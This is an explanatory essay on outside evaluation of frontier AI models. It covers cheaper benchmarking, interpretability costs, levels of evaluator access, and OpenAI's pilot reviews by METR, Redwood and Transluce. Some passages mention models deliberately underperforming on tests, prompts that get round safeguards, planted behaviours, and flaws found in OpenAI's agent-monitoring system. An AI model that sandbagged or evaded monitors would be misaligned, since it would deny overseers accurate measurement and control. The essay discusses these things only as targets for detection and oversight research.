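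An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. With *a* = 2, the item's information is then 1. If the model's ability is two units above the item's difficulty, the model succeeds 98% of the time and the information falls to 0.07, so about 14 such items provide as much information as one well-matched item.

Suppose a test has 500 items with an average information of 0.2 for the models of interest, and that abilities typically differ by about one unit. The full test has a standard error of 0.10. Using 25 random items would raise it to 0.45, but using the 25 best-matched items, with an information of 1 each, would raise it only to 0.20. If all items cost the same to run, the best-matched set would cut the cost by 95% and double the standard error. An error of 0.20 is often small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to separate two close competitors.

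The subset can become almost useless for measuring a much better model. If the new model is 2.5 units above the older ones, it gets more than 99% of those 25 items right. Their total information is then only about 0.7, and the standard error is 1.2. The items that would measure the new model well may be ones no older model solved, and the old results can't be used to tell which of those are just hard and which are broken.

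New models may also be strong in different areas from older ones. The formula gives each model a single ability, so it can't represent a model that has become much better at using a web browser but not at programming. Training on some of the items would cause a similar problem, because those that were hard for older models would be easy for the new one.

Agent benchmarks have the added difficulty that few agents have taken them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* uses leaderboard data covering only 13 to 38 agents per benchmark, with two scaffolds each, and reports that this limits any selection method based on past results. With 13 agents, an item unrelated to ability has roughly a 4% chance of correlating above 0.5 with the total score. In a pool of 500 such items, about 20 would look informative by luck.

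It is therefore sensible to add a random sample of the other items to the chosen subset and to run the full test on some new models. If the subset predicts these models' full scores badly, the testers need to choose a new one.

*EarlyEval* keeps all the tasks and saves money by predicting from the early steps of an attempt whether it will succeed. On three benchmarks, this used far fewer tokens and kept each agent's success rate and ranking close to the original. In each test, the method learned from all but one agent and predicted results for the one left out. It could still misjudge a new kind of agent that often starts badly and then recovers.

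### The cost of a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders require most of their resources before anyone takes a measurement. Suppose a model has 60 layers and 5,000 numbers in each activation. A dictionary with a million entries needs about 10 billion weights for its encoder and decoder, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. One such dictionary for every layer takes up 1.2 terabytes in total.

The training data are much larger. For eight billion tokens, the activations from one layer fill 80 terabytes, and those from all 60 layers fill 4.8 petabytes. Researchers can avoid storing the activations by running the model again for each dictionary, but this requires more computation.

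As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about two weeks for one of these dictionaries and 20,000 hours for all 60. At $2.50 an hour, all 60 would cost $50,000, not counting repeat runs with other sizes, penalties or random starting weights. A dictionary with 16,000 entries has less than 2% as many weights, so a university group can afford one for a single layer, but a collection on the scale of Gemma Scope 2 is much harder to pay for.

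Outsiders therefore usually depend on the dictionaries a developer releases, and inherit the developer's choices of training text, layers and penalty. For closed models they have no alternative, because they can't record the activations however much they spend.

### What each level of access permits

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access to a model's inputs and outputs, grey-box access to some of its internals, and white-box access to all of them. A finer division shows which checks become possible:

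| What evaluators can use | What they can check |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test scores; whether clever prompts get round the safeguards |
| Written reasoning | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, deliberate underperformance or a lack of ability |
| Token probabilities | Likelihood scores; how probable a rare answer is |
| Activations | What probes and dictionaries detect; what the model uses, if evaluators can change the activations |
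| Weights or fine-tuning | Whether training brings out a hidden ability; whether tools can find a planted behaviour |
| Internal code, records and staff | Whether monitors cover all the traffic; how the company trained the model and tested its safeguards |

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators who see only outputs need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Evaluators with access to token probabilities can calculate the probability of that exact answer from a single run.

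Even when evaluators can see only a model's outputs, the version they test matters. The public version may refuse dangerous requests, so its score is weak evidence of what the model could do if someone got past the refusals. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators a version without refusal training and letting them turn off the safety filters.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to two versions of the model and its raw reasoning through an online interface, and OpenAI answered some questions. METR could look for cheating in the reasoning, but it couldn't train a probe because it didn't have the model's activations. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report.

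Evaluators also need time to use deeper access. The investigators in the sandbagging game had the models' weights and still got most of their verdicts wrong, partly because they ran out of time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists eight days for one group's biology tests of GPT-5.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they tested.

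### Remote access and withdrawn models

Evaluators can study a model's internals without having their own copy of it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, runs large open models on shared hardware. Researchers write an experiment with nnsight, a library for recording and changing activations, and send it to the service. The service runs the experiment on the model and returns the values they asked for. This helps researchers who can't afford the hardware, but it covers only models whose weights are public.

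Companies could offer something similar for closed models. Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, or evaluations on the company's premises. Both reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it. For example, outsiders can work out some details of a model's design from its token probabilities alone.

Evaluators can also lose access to a model. METR couldn't re-estimate the time horizons of some older models because they were no longer available, and stored answers don't show how a model would have done on new tasks. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep access to older versions so that others can repeat the work. Without that access, a developer's published score may become impossible to check within a year or two.

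### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Some questions can't be answered by studying the model, such as whether a company's monitors read everything they are supposed to. METR and Redwood Research piloted deeper access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and they had to use company devices that never left the building.

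METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The review is good evidence of faults in the earlier system, but it can't show that the new one works. Letting the same researchers repeat their attacks would be a simple way to test it.

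OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose anything it removed. Readers can't judge from the summary how serious the weaknesses were or how thoroughly two people could search in three weeks.

### Who controls the findings

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues add that a leaked description of a weak safeguard could help attackers, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time.

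Evaluators reply that information about a model's risks often overlaps with what companies consider trade secrets. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The companies also choose their reviewers, who may want to be invited back. METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

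Even accurate reports can mislead if a company influences which ones are published. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments and find serious problems in three, but the company blocks two of those three reports. The public sees serious problems in one of eight assessments, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 30%.

In November, OpenAI announced assessments by four organisations, including METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one, a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The most important results could therefore go unpublished, since OpenAI may use its most capable models internally well before releasing them. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's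 board.

Critics point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one researcher's complaint that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, where they might learn about problems nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

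The new terms improve on the summer pilot in one respect. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or refused, and can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

The case for secrecy is strongest for source code and working attacks, and much weaker for conclusions and error rates. An evaluator could report that a monitor caught 60 of 100 staged attacks without explaining how the other 40 got through. Attackers would learn something from that number, but much less than from the attacks themselves, and the public could compare it with later detection rates.

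Openness about results wouldn't remove auditors' incentives to please the companies they audit. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares a market of AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of compute and facilities, which removes one source of pressure. But it still needs OpenAI's permission for the larger assessment it hopes to carry out in 2027.
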